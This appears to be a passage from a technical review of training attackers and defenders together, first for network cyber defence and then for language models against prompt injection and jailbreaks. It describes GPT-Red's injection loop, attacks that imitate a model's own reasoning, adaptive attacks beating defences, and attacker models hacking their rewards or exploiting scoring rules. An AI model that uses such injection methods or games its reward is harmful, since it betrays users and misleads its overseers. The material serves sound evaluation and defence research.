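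If an administrator then swaps the positions of host 7 and an unimportant laptop in the list, the policy now protects the laptop, even though the computer network hasn't changed. Adding a fourteenth machine to CAGE 2 enlarges the input and output, which adds about 3,850 untrained weights when each hidden layer has 256 units.

Designers can leave empty slots for future machines. CAGE 4 similarly gives each subnet a fixed number of slots and varies how many machines fill them. This accommodates networks of different sizes, but a policy can still memorise what each slot usually contains.

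### Policies that read the network as a graph

A graph-based policy has no slots. Each machine is a node with a list of features, such as its type and recent alerts, and connections between machines are edges. King and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. Each machine's features are averaged with those of its neighbours.
2. A small neural network turns the average into a new description of the machine. It uses the same weights for every machine.
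3. A second round repeats this, so that each description also reflects machines two connections away.
4. A final layer, again with the same weights everywhere, scores every possible action on each machine.
5. The policy converts all the scores into probabilities and picks an action.

If hᵢ is the description of machine i, steps 1 and 2 amount to

new hᵢ = σ(W × average of h over machine i and its neighbours + b)

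where W and b are learned weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Neither W nor b depends on the number of machines or their order. A new machine adds another set of scores without adding any weights, and reordering the list just reorders the scores.

After two rounds, the policy still can't compare a machine with one on the far side of the network. King and colleagues therefore built a second version that also gives every machine a summary of the whole network. For comparison, they built a third version that uses graph layers but then puts the descriptions back into fixed slots.

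Each version was trained in Yawning Titan for 5 million steps on a single random network, then tested on 50 new networks of the same size. A score of 1 means that red never compromised a machine.

| Policy | 10 machines | 20 machines | 40 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy with fixed slots | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Graph layers with fixed slots | 0.42 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Graph, no summary | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
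| Graph with summary | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.996 |

The graph policies without slots transferred much better, except that the simpler one barely beat the ordinary policy on 10 machines. Oddly, both did best on the largest networks. King and colleagues suggest that training on a larger network gave them more varied experience. Each policy was trained on only one network, so the results could also be partly due to which network was drawn.

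In CAGE 2, this flexibility came with slightly lower scores. On the original network, the average scores summed over both attackers and all three game lengths were −54.57 for CardiffUni, −60.14 for the graph policy with a summary, and −62.08 for the simpler graph policy. The graph policy with fixed slots scored −57.30, so part of the gap to CardiffUni does not come from giving up slots.

The advantage of the slot-free policies appeared when the researchers shuffled the list of machines. Both slot-free policies' scores changed by less than 2%. The fixed-slot policy's score fell to −1,951, almost as bad as choosing actions at random, although the network itself was the same.

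Adding one machine made the slot-free policies only slightly worse. Removing an enterprise server hurt the simpler policy, which then concentrated on the enterprise subnet and rarely defended the user subnet. Both policies did poorly when the researchers added eight user machines to the original 13, so a policy that can run on a larger network may not defend it well.

*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) presents another approach, called TERLA, and tests it on CAGE 4. TERLA compresses the graph into 70 numbers, whatever the size of the network, and its policy chooses from five general actions, including "do nothing" and "re-image the most compromised host". A fixed rule then uses the alerts to identify that host.

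CAGE 4 has five blue agents. Four defend one subnet each, with room for 16 machines, and the fifth defends three subnets with room for 48 in total. The table shows average scores over 100 exercises of 500 steps.

| Defence | Average score |
|---|---|
| No action | −6,650 |
| Random actions | −5,150 |
| Five ordinary PPO agents | −2,825 |
| Five separate TERLA agents | −2,773 |
| One TERLA agent used in all five places | −2,048 |

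The separate TERLA agents did about as well as ordinary PPO, so there is no sign that they got worse at the original task. The single agent did better, possibly because it learned from experience in all five places. However, Dudman and Bull tested it in the same five places where it trained. The number of active machines varied between exercises, but doing well under that variation is much weaker evidence of transfer than doing well on a new network.

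The experiment also doesn't show how much the graph contributed, since the fixed rule chose the target. All these agents were weak by CAGE 4 standards. KEEP's published score is −194. King and colleagues' CAGE 4 entry, which used the graph policy with a summary, finished fifth overall and first among entries without hand-written rules.

### Fitting the simulator

An agent can train against varied attackers on varied networks and still learn to depend on rules that exist only in the simulator. Emerson and colleagues think that the bugs they found in CAGE 2 probably caused this kind of overfitting, but rules that work as intended can cause it too.

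McFadden and colleagues studied one such rule, the order in which red and blue act. They trained MiniCAGE defenders under one order and tested them under others.

| Trained with | Tested with red first | Tested with blue first | Tested with random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red first | −15.8 | −21.0 | −18.3 |
| Blue first | −72.7 | −17.2 | −45.5 |
| Random order | −28.4 | −19.9 | −24.6 |

The defender trained with blue moving first lost more than four times as many points when red moved first. A defender trained for that order lost only 15.8 points, so almost all of the drop is due to overfitting. The defender trained with red moving first was much less affected by the opposite change. One plausible explanation is that blue has to learn to clean up after attacks when it moves second, but can rely on preventing them when it moves first.

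Training under the less convenient move order can work better than training under a mixture of orders. Randomising the order in training helped, but training with red first helped more. It beat random-order training when red moved first and when the order was random, and did about equally well when blue moved first.

CAGE 4 has a less visible rule about actions that take several steps, such as Restore, which takes five. If a blue agent receives a new order while it is busy, the simulator silently discards the order but still subtracts a point if it was a Restore. The official observation doesn't include whether the agent is busy, so KEEP and H-MARL Expert use code that reads this directly from the simulator.

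When Rice and colleagues switched off that check after training, KEEP lost about 100 more points per exercise. H-MARL Expert lost about 146 more, which more than doubled its usual loss of about 131. Yet the simulator carried out exactly the same actions for H-MARL Expert as before, so the network was no less safe. The extra loss came entirely from penalties for orders that had no effect.

### From a simulator to a cyber range

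A cyber range is a network of virtual machines running real operating systems and software. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained graph-based defenders in the MAL Simulator and then ran them on a range with 37 virtual machines. During training they varied the attacker, its starting point and the network, which covers much of what is usually done to prevent overfitting.

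An automated tool called Lore attacked the range for two hours at a time. It took a fast route to the payroll server in its "guided" setting and spread more randomly in its "exploratory" setting. The defender checked for new alerts every 30 seconds and could then shut down a machine or block its traffic to other subnets. In some exercises, simulated users sent emails, opened files and logged in to other machines.

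At each step, blue lost points for every machine that red controlled and every machine that blue had taken offline, and it lost more points for more important machines. The researchers trained one agent on accurate alerts and another with 1% of alerts missing and a 1% rate of false alerts. They compared both agents with a simple rule that acts on every alert, with doing nothing, and with five people experienced in reading security logs. The table shows average scores.

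| Defender | Guided, no users | Guided, users | Exploratory, no users | Exploratory, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −2,904 | −2,883 | −11,020 | −10,875 |
| Simple rule | −4,721 | −9,525 | −11,586 | −12,157 |
| Trained on accurate alerts | −6,307 | −13,205 | −12,422 | −14,270 |
| Trained with noisy alerts | −3,214 | −5,812 | −7,779 | −8,597 |
| People | n/a | −2,956 | n/a | −2,875 |

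The agent trained on accurate alerts was good at stopping red. With no users present, it cut the exploratory attacker's damage from about 11,000 points to about 900. But it took so many machines offline that it scored worse than both the simple rule and doing nothing in all four conditions. In its simulator every alert had meant an attack, but on the range some alerts were false.

With users present, each type of attack event that the defender monitored had about a 3.3% chance of a false alert at every step, or about eight false alerts per type over 240 steps. A mistaken response lost many points because blue had no action to bring a machine back. Shutting down one office computer at the start lost 5 points per step, or 1,200 over the exercise. Three such mistakes would outweigh all the damage the guided attacker did to an undefended network.

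Training with noise helped a great deal, even though the real rate of false alerts was higher than 1%. The agent trained this way beat the simple rule in every condition. Nyberg and colleagues reasonably call this promising, but the agent beat doing nothing only against the exploratory attacker. That advantage is uncertain because the agent's scores varied widely and there were only seven or eight exercises per condition.

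The result against the guided attacker also depends on how the scoring weighs security against availability. With users present, the noise-trained agent would do better than an idle one only if damage from the attack counted about 3.4 times as much.

People did far better than every program against the exploratory attacker, mainly because they recognised false alerts. Only two people faced that attacker and three faced the guided one, but the gap of more than 5,000 points is too large to dismiss.

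The researchers also removed up to three machines at random before exercises, which made no significant difference to any defender. This was an easy test because the guided attacker did not target those machines.

The technical problems they list show how many small assumptions a simulator contains. Commands to shut down a machine sometimes failed, although the agents assumed they always worked. In an early version, blocking a machine's traffic also blocked its alerts, so blue could no longer see what happened on it. Simulated users turned machines back on after blue shut them down, until the researchers removed that ability. A configuration mistake left red's first machine unmonitored throughout, so blue could never expel red completely, although it could in the simulator.

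In some early rounds Lore was broken, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping it. They found the fault only when they compared the defenders' results with those of a defender that did nothing.

### What each remedy leaves untouched

| Remedy | What it can reduce | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised networks | Memorised positions and layouts | New attack actions, simulator errors |
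| Varied attackers | Dependence on one attacker's habits | Actions that no training attacker has, unfamiliar networks |
| Noisy alerts and varied rules | Trust in perfect alerts or a fixed turn order | Events that the simulator can't produce |
| Retraining after each exercise | Weaknesses that the exercise exposed | Weaknesses that it didn't expose |
| Replay of old exercises | Forgetting | Anything new |

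Training on randomised networks works best with a policy that has no fixed slots, and the benefit may take time to appear. In Rice and colleagues' comparison, KEEP trained on a single CAGE 4 layout did better at first than a version trained on fresh layouts, but finished 70 points behind it. They ran this comparison only once, and the gap could be chance, because identical training runs with different random seeds ended up to 127 points apart in another of their experiments.

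In 2021, Molina-Markham and colleagues went further, proposing that designers write a program that randomly generates whole defence tasks, including the network and the behaviour of its users and the attacker. The designer then has to state the range of conditions the agent should handle, which also makes it clearer when not to trust the agent. But the program can only generate conditions that the designer thought to include.

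Retraining agents directly on each exercise is difficult because one exercise contains very little data. A two-hour exercise on the Swedish range gives 240 decisions, while Nyberg and colleagues trained their agents on 2 million. Collecting that many on the range would take almost two years of nonstop exercises. In practice, somebody has to add what the exercise revealed to the simulator and retrain the agents there, which exposes them again to the simulator's other errors. The researchers suggest training in the simulator first and then fine-tuning on data from the real network.

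Retraining blue only on the latest exercise can also make it forget what it learned from earlier ones, as happens when it trains against only the latest opponent. Replaying old exercises protects against this, but can teach blue the wrong behaviour if its policy has a fixed slot for each host. If host 7 used to be the database server and is now a laptop, replaying exercises from before the change teaches blue to protect the laptop as if it were the database server.

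## Testing what a trained agent has learned

A blue agent may score well in its training exercises without having learned to defend networks more generally. A thorough test has five steps, and each can expose a failure that the others miss. Testing a red agent works the same way with the roles swapped.

### Step 1: Hold out whole groups of exercises

Testing on a random share of the data, as is usual in most machine learning, works badly for red-blue training. If a designer has 10,000 exercises, spread evenly over five attackers and four networks, and sets aside 2,000 at random for testing, each combination of attacker and network appears about 400 times in training and 100 times in the test. A blue agent that has memorised the attackers' routes will pass, because it meets the same attackers on the same networks. Changing only the gym's random seed between training and testing has the same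 flaw.

The designer should instead hold out whole groups:

- **Attackers:** at least one red agent never appears in training. A cheap way to get one is to edit an existing script, as King and colleagues did when they made B-line and Meander skip half their turns.
- **Networks:** the test networks have layouts and sizes that blue hasn't met.
- **Techniques:** no training attacker uses the held-out action. If two attackers share a stealthy exploit, holding out only one of them leaves the exploit in training.
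- **Later dates:** blue trains on software flaws and attacks known before a certain day, and the test uses newer ones. This matters most for language models, which may have read a published solution to an older puzzle.

If a test changes both the attacker and the network, a lower score doesn't show which change caused it, so it's best to change one at a time.

A lower score may also mean that the held-out exercise is harder for any defender. To separate the two, the designer can train a reference agent on the held-out condition and compare:

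overfitting gap = reference agent's score − tested agent's score

Both agents are scored in the held-out condition, and a large gap between their scores is a bad result. The gap was 43 points for the B-line specialist that McFadden and colleagues tested against Meander. If both agents do badly and the gap is small, the exercise is probably just hard.

A thousand exercises against one held-out attacker give a precise score against that attacker, but little information about how the agent would do against others. Testing against several held-out attackers, with fewer exercises each, is more informative. Designers also need a second held-out group that they don't use until the end, because once they use scores against the first group to choose between agents, that group has become part of training.

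### Step 2: Play every saved red against every saved blue

If the designer saved copies of both agents during training, each red version can play each blue version. The results form a cross-play table. The example below uses invented numbers and gives the percentage of exercises that red wins. B1 and R1 are the oldest versions, saved at the same time, and B4 and R4 are the newest.

| Invented success rates for red (%) | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
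|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 90 |
| B2 | 35 | 50 | 65 | 80 |
| B3 | 20 | 35 | 50 | 65 |
| B4 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |

During training, the designer sees only the diagonal of the table, where each red agent plays the blue agent from the same stage of training. Red wins 50% of these matches throughout, so neither side seems to improve. The full table shows that both improve steadily, with each new version doing better than the last against every version of its opponent.

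Cycling and forgetting can produce the same diagonal. The next table, also invented, compares the oldest and newest blue versions in all three cases.

| Pattern | Red's success against B1, from R1 to R4 (%) | Red's success against B4, from R1 to R4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 50, 65, 80, 90 | 10, 20, 35, 50 |
| Cycling | 50, 65, 50, 35 | 65, 50, 35, 50 |
| Forgetting by blue | 50, 65, 80, 90 | 70, 45, 35, 50 |

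In the cycling case, R4 beats B1 only 35% of the time, less often than R1 did. Red and blue have both changed strategy without becoming stronger overall. In the forgetting case, red has improved, since R4 beats B1 90% of the time. But the oldest red beats the newest blue 70% of the time, so blue has lost a defence it used to have. Testing B4 only against R3 and R4 would miss both problems, because those results are the same in every row.

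Each cell needs enough exercises to show such differences. With 100 exercises, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With 400, the margin is about 5 points, and filling all 16 cells takes 6,400 exercises. A designer who can't run that many should start with the newest blue agent against the oldest red and the oldest blue against the newest red.

Red and blue versions from the same training run may also share blind spots. "A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning", which introduced PSRO, tested for this by pairing agents from separate runs. If blue does well against its own training partner but much worse against an equally experienced red from another run, it has overfitted to its partner.

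### Step 3: Train a new attacker against the frozen defender

A cross-play table includes only the attackers that training happened to produce. The next test is to freeze blue's policy and train a new red agent solely to beat it.

This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because the new attacker A′ may not be the strongest one. If v is the value of the game and u(A′) is blue's return against A′, then

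v − u(A′) ≤ exploitability

For example, if the value v is 0 and the new attacker lowers blue's return to −20, blue's exploitability is at least 20 and could be much higher. A successful attack proves that blue has a weakness, but an attack may fail only because the search was poor. In most cyber gyms v is unknown, so researchers report how much worse blue does against the new attacker than against the usual one.

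*Approximate exploitability* (2020) suggests also measuring how much training the attacker needs to exploit an agent. A tester can plot red's success against the length of its training. If the curve is still rising when the training budget runs out, the test hasn't shown how weak blue is.

*A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) ran this kind of test on H-MARL Expert, a leading published defender for CAGE 4. The main attacker had two parts. A language model, which did not change during training, set a goal every 20 steps or after a failed action, and a small network trained with PPO then chose an action at every step. The study also tested each part alone, using 200 exercises per attacker.

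| Attacker | Exercises in which red took over at least one machine |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0% |
| Best of 14 language models alone | 30% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B (a security model) with reinforcement learning | 94% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (a general model) with reinforcement learning | 100% |

The first attacker had learned to repeat one scanning action at almost every step, so a tester who had only that attacker would have wrongly concluded that the defender was perfect. Shaikh and colleagues explain that they designed the reward for the combined system and didn't tune it for reinforcement learning alone. Testers can catch a weak attacker by first running it on an undefended network. If it fails there too, its failure against the defender is no evidence of a good defence.

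The 100% figure is also weaker evidence against the defender than it looks, because it counts an exercise as a success for red if red takes over a single machine at any point in up to 500 steps. H-MARL Expert works by finding signs of intrusion and restoring the affected machine, so red is expected to take over some machines even when the defence works as designed. The paper doesn't report the defender's score, or how often CAGE 4's standard scripted attacker takes over a machine. That attacker may well succeed in nearly every exercise too, since the defender loses about 131 points per exercise against it.

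*Trident* measures the damage to the defender's score. Its trainable language model uses a summary of earlier exercises to produce a complete attack strategy, which a second model turns into a program. Compared with the standard attacker, the resulting attacks worsened the scores of four CAGE 4 defenders by an average of 628%. If this figure is the increase in points lost, a defender that usually loses 131 points would lose about 950. The researchers barred the attacker from reading hidden simulator data, such as which machines were decoys. Without that rule, part of the damage could have come from information that no real attacker has.

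Finding a large weakness in a defender doesn't always require training an attacker. In tests by Rice and colleagues, a standard attack script with hand-edited settings increased two defenders' losses about sixfold. Such edits take minutes to write, so it is sensible to try a few first.

If blue does badly, the designer can train it further against the new attacker, as Potteiger and colleagues did with KEEP. The next test then needs another new attacker, because blue has trained against this one.

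### The gap between static and adaptive tests

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, while an adaptive test lets the attacker adjust to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 12 defences for language models. Some are meant to stop users from getting harmful answers, and others to stop a model from following malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads.

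Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers attacked each one with the automated method they thought most likely to work, and gave it plenty of computing power. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For example, a benchmark's static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a defence that trains the model on examples of attacks. Adaptive attacks on the same benchmark succeeded 96% of the time.

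Attackers can do better if they know how a defence works. An automated attack on a defence called MELON succeeded 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% with it. A test report should therefore state what the attacker knew and how many attempts it had.

Automated attacks also missed weaknesses that people found. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded in every case. Because the human result combines all participants, it doesn't show that one person would do better than one program.

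The exact rates probably don't apply to network defence, because an attacker testing prompts can easily make many attempts and get feedback on each, while a real intruder may be expelled after one mistake. But B-line and Meander are also static tests, so a low loss against them is weak evidence of how blue would do against an attacker that adapts.

### Step 4: Report the spread and the worst cases

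An average can hide rare disasters. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the measure behind the worst-5% scores in the reward comparison, averages the worst share α of results, and the tester chooses α. With n test exercises and k = αn,

CVaR = (sum of the k worst results) / k

Suppose a blue agent loses these points in 20 invented exercises, sorted from best to worst:

8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 11, 12, 12, 12, 13, 13, 14, 14, 15, 16, 20, 80, 120

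The average loss is 21 points. For the worst 10%, k = 2, so the CVaR is (80 + 120)/2 = 100 points. If a second agent lost 24 points on average and never more than 26, most organisations would prefer it to the first, despite its worse average. There was a milder conflict of this kind in MiniCAGE, where the sparse positive reward gave a better average than the standard reward but a worse CVaR.

The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the results, would hide the problem. It runs from 10.5 to 14.5 points for the first agent, which makes that agent look very steady.

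CVaR needs a large sample. With 20 exercises, the worst 5% is a single exercise, so one lucky or unlucky result determines the CVaR. Bates and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 exercises, so the worst 5% contained 50 exercises.

Testing a claim about one finished agent takes many test exercises but only one training run. Rice and colleagues found that KEEP's average over 100 CAGE 4 exercises has a standard error of about 6.3 points. Two tests of the same policy on the same set of network seeds differed by up to 14.9 points, because the official test script fixes the randomness in the simulator but not in the policy's choices. The top two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard are 4.65 points apart. If both vary as much as KEEP, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size would require about 2,900 exercises per agent.

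This noise also inflates the score of an agent chosen from many candidates. If a designer tests 20 equally good checkpoints in 100 exercises each and picks the one with the highest score, that score will be about 12 points too high on average. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new exercises removes this bias.

A claim that one training method is better than another needs several training runs of each. If s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the true difference between the methods, the number of runs per method needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly

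n ≈ 16(s/d)²

Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with a partly corrected version of its published training code. The three agents averaged about −190, −219 and −317 points. The standard deviation of these averages is about 66, but three runs are too few to give more than a rough idea of how much results vary between runs.

| Runs per method | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection | In points, if s = 66 |
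|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 standard deviations | 118 |
| 20 | 0.9 standard deviations | 59 |
| 50 | 0.6 standard deviations | 37 |

Five runs, the minimum that McFadden and colleagues recommend, can support a claim about a very large difference but not a moderate one. Claims about reliability need more runs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of training runs go badly wrong, a designer needs 59 runs without a failure. Few teams can afford that many runs with a large language model, so it's reasonable for them to make claims only about the particular model they trained.

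The warning signs in this step are a CVaR far worse than the average, a single run far from the others, and a claimed improvement smaller than the test could detect.

### Step 5: Check real outcomes, then use a realistic range

If the first four steps all use the training reward as their score, they will not reveal a fault in that reward. Testers therefore also need an independent measure, such as the ground truth score, the number of stolen files or the minutes a service was offline. If blue does poorly on that measure, the result is bad, even if blue earns a high training reward against every attacker.

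Rice and colleagues show how much this can change a comparison. H-MARL Expert scored about 51 points better than KEEP, but about 40 of those points came from smaller penalties for using Restore. Those points matter if restoring a machine disrupts its users as much as the penalty implies, but they aren't evidence that red did less damage.

The new measure also needs a precise definition. In another experiment, Rice and colleagues added a hand-written rule that could overrule KEEP. By one criterion, 65.2% of the rule's restores were correct, compared with 45.6% of KEEP's. Yet adding the rule lowered KEEP's score by 333 points when the rule sent orders to agents that were still busy, mostly because the simulator deducted points for every Restore. When the rule waited until the agents were free, the experiment showed no detectable difference in score. Reporting only the share of correct restores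 would have hidden the 333-point drop.

After these simulator tests, blue should defend a cyber range with real software. Hicks and colleagues recommend checking that observations, actions and their effects in the simulator match those on realistic systems. If a restore takes one step in the simulator but ten minutes on the range, it's better to find out before a full exercise. They also cite a UK defence project that moved an agent from the PrimAITE simulator to a system of virtual machines and physical hardware with some success, though this took a lot of engineering.

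The last test should include human attackers. Nyberg and colleagues' range study used an automated attacker, so it doesn't show how its agents would perform against a person. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers full details of the defence, since real attackers may learn those details. The same testers should also attack a network with no active defender and one with a simple rule-based defender. They will learn the network as they go, so different teams should face the defenders in different orders.

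An agent has clearly failed if it does worse than no defender at all, as both trained agents did against the guided attacker on that range. The result is also bad if people succeed by a route that no automated attacker found, because the search in step 3 was then too weak. A good result is harder to interpret, because human exercises are expensive and there will be few of them. Even after ten exercises without a breach, the true breach rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

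### Where to start on a small budget

The easiest useful test is to run the trained blue agent against a few hand-edited attackers and on unfamiliar networks, while recording an outcome that the reward leaves out. It requires no new training, and if the agent fails, the more demanding tests can wait until the designer has fixed the problem.

| Order | Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
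|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Held-out attackers, networks, techniques and dates | Overfitting to the training exercises | How blue copes with changes that nobody held out |
| 1, at the same time | A measure outside the reward | A high score without a good outcome | Resistance to new attackers |
| 2 | Cross-play between saved versions | Cycling and forgetting | Weaknesses that no saved attacker exploits |
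| 3 | A newly trained attacker | That blue has a particular weakness | That blue has no weaknesses |
| 4 | Repeated training runs | Whether a training method works reliably | Whether the simulator is realistic |
| 5 | A realistic range with human attackers | Failures on real software and against human ingenuity | How often rare failures happen |

CVaR has no row of its own because testers can calculate it from the results of any test with enough exercises.

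## Training prompt-injection attackers and defenders together

*GPT-Red*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, describes in detail a red-blue loop for language models. The red agent writes prompt injections, and the blue agents are language models doing ordinary work.

A prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. In an indirect injection, the text is in material that the model reads while it works. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise her emails, and one email tells the assistant to send her files to a stranger. In a direct injection, the attacker types into the chat and tries to override the developer's rules. A jailbreak is a different attack, in which a user seeks harmful help that the model should refuse to give anyone. GPT-Red trained on all three, but less on jailbreaks.

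### What the attacker can see and change

In indirect-injection exercises, GPT-Red is allowed to change one tool response, such as a search result, or a few unimportant files. It must not change privileged files, such as the file holding a user's standing instructions to a coding agent. Its input usually includes the user's latest message and the original text at the injection point.

GPT-Red can also test draft attacks on the defender a limited number of times. After a trial, it sometimes sees everything the defender did, and often the probability the defender assigned to each piece of text it wrote. Someone who plants an attack on a web page would normally get much less feedback, although a patient attacker could practise on the same model through a paid account.

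These trials make a large difference. OpenAI compared an attacker that revised its draft after each trial with one that made the same number of independent attempts. The first broke the defender more often, and its lead grew with the number of trials.

### The seven steps

One exercise goes like this:

1. The training program picks a task, a starting set of files and a defender.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attack should achieve, such as sending a secret key to an outside address. It also gives GPT-Red the information that the attacker may have.
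3. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and submits one. The program discards the trial runs.
4. The program checks that the attack is valid. An invalid attack gets a reward of 0.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The program computes a reward for each side.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The attacker earns its reward if its attack obeys the restrictions and achieves its goal. To earn its own reward, the defender has to ignore the malicious instruction and finish its original task, so it can't do well by stopping work whenever something looks suspicious. The rewards usually don't sum to zero, because neither side succeeds if the defender resists the attack but gets the task wrong.

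Without the zero reward in step 4, GPT-Red could learn to hack its reward by breaking the format of a tool's output or by editing text that a real attacker couldn't reach. The zero reward works only as well as the checks that detect this cheating. OpenAI uses both ordinary programs and language models as checkers and calls them highly effective, but it bases this claim on a qualitative assessment and gives no error rate.

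The attackers found ways to exploit the scoring. In one exercise, the defender's rules banned special symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the checking program counted as a violation. Most people wouldn't call that a security failure. The paper describes such edge cases as common tricks and uses a collection of them as one of its tests of GPT-5.6, so part of the robustness it measures is skill at handling ambiguous rules.

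### What happened to the attacker's strategies

In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often converged on a narrow class of attacks. Adding more defenders, especially ones robust to different attacks, encouraged it to search for each one's particular weakness. OpenAI demonstrated this by training an attacker against nine frozen defenders and replaying each successful attack against the other eight. Many attacks didn't transfer, so the attacker had learned to tailor them to individual defenders.

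OpenAI also trained attackers against a fixed defender. These attackers did better against that defender but worse against held-out ones, and they were more likely to collapse onto a few strategies. The theory of best responses predicts this, but the paper doesn't show the results, so readers can't judge the size of the effect.

The paper includes a form of cross-play. On one set of direct injections, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every saved defender, which is good evidence that the attacker was not cycling. The paper doesn't discuss whether the defenders forgot how to stop old attacks.

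Defenders also benefited from a changing opponent. In a smaller controlled experiment, OpenAI trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model with a prompt, the same model with access to trials, and an attacker that was learning. The defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and were the most robust on held-out tests.

For the full run, OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and trained it against a suite of earlier models, using about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model. In a copy of a public competition with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red found working attacks on 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants against the same model, according to OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red*. After practising on a simulation, it also successfully attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's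 office. The paper cautions that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

### How GPT-5.6 did

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's training, so GPT-5.6 did not take part in this self-play. This is closer to training against a fixed opponent, though one whose attacks are much more varied than a script's. OpenAI had done the same for several earlier models with weaker versions of GPT-Red, which also creates a slow loop where each new model trains against a stronger attacker than the previous one did.

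OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's indirect injections by how often each succeeded over several trials, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which the model edits files and runs commands.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Who wrote the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of attacks, held-out datasets, held-out coding tasks | Mostly GPT-Red | Resisted more than 50% in every group, and 89% in the best |
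| New attacks in a copy of the public competition | GPT-Red, with trials against GPT-5.6 | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | An attacker that specialised in them | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | Failed on 0.05% |
| Attacks saved from the public competition | People | Resisted all of them, after OpenAI corrected one grading error |

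The attacks in the third row contain text written to look like the defender's private reasoning, so the defender mistakes the attacker's instruction for its own conclusion. An early version of GPT-Red found this method, and the paper's largest gain is against it.

GPT-5.6's failure rate in these tests ranges from zero to almost half. The model did worst on the test in the first row, which is also the most informative about unfamiliar attacks because it holds out whole groups. OpenAI selected those attacks partly for their past success, so the rates there are higher than an ordinary mix would produce. OpenAI also warns that errors in the labels and scoring prevent any model from reaching 100% on some tests.

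A 4% success rate is low for one attempt, but attackers can try again. If each attempt independently had a 4% chance, an attacker with 20 attempts would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. But some scenarios are probably much easier to attack than others, so the successes would be concentrated in those.

### How far to trust these results

The most serious weakness is that GPT-Red generated both the training attacks and most of the test attacks. A model that had learned the patterns in GPT-Red's attacks, without learning to distrust instructions in general, would do well on many of these tests. Holding out the stronger half of the attacks doesn't fully solve this, since GPT-Red generated both halves. The held-out coding tasks are a better test of whether the defence works in a new setting, but they use the same attacker.

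The human-written attacks come from another source, but people wrote them against earlier models, and GPT-5.6 only had to resist a fixed list. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that passing such a static test is weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker that adapts.

In the copy of the competition, GPT-Red adapted by revising its drafts in response to GPT-5.6's outputs. But OpenAI had trained GPT-Red's weights against models only up to GPT-5.5. The paper doesn't report training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, so the 4% figure is a lower bound on what a specialised attacker could achieve. OpenAI could test this by continuing to train GPT-Red against a frozen GPT-5.6, and may do so when it builds the next version.

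It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. The paper compares GPT-5.6 with earlier production models, which differ from it in many other ways. A version of GPT-5.6 trained without these attacks would have been a much better baseline. The controlled experiment with three kinds of attacker partly addresses this problem, but it used a smaller defender and only direct injections.

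OpenAI's later testing adds little. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, reports that the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 against known prompt injections in connectors, which link a model to services such as email. GPT-5.5 Instant had already scored 1.000, so this test can no longer detect an improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes third-party red-teaming for jailbreaks rather than prompt injections.

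Outside testers would also have trouble repeating the main experiments, because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal. This is sensible for an attack tool, but anyone who wanted to confirm the results independently would have to build a strong attacker and train it against GPT-5.6.

OpenAI says GPT-5.6 became more robust without losing general abilities or refusing more legitimate requests.

### One model in both roles

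A year earlier, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, a much smaller loop that trains a single model against jailbreaks by having it play both red and blue.

Each exercise starts with a simple request, either harmful or harmless. The model first plays the red role, rewriting a harmful request so that it looks innocent, or a harmless one so that it looks dangerous. It then plays the blue role and answers the rewritten request. The model reasons before it writes in each role, and neither role sees the other's reasoning.

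A separate classifier then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. The defender's reward has one part for avoiding harm and another for refusing only when it should. With each part worth 1 point, the main cases are:

| Request | Answer | Harm part | Refusal part | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
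| Harmful | Harmful help | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Ordinary help | +1 | +1 | +2 |
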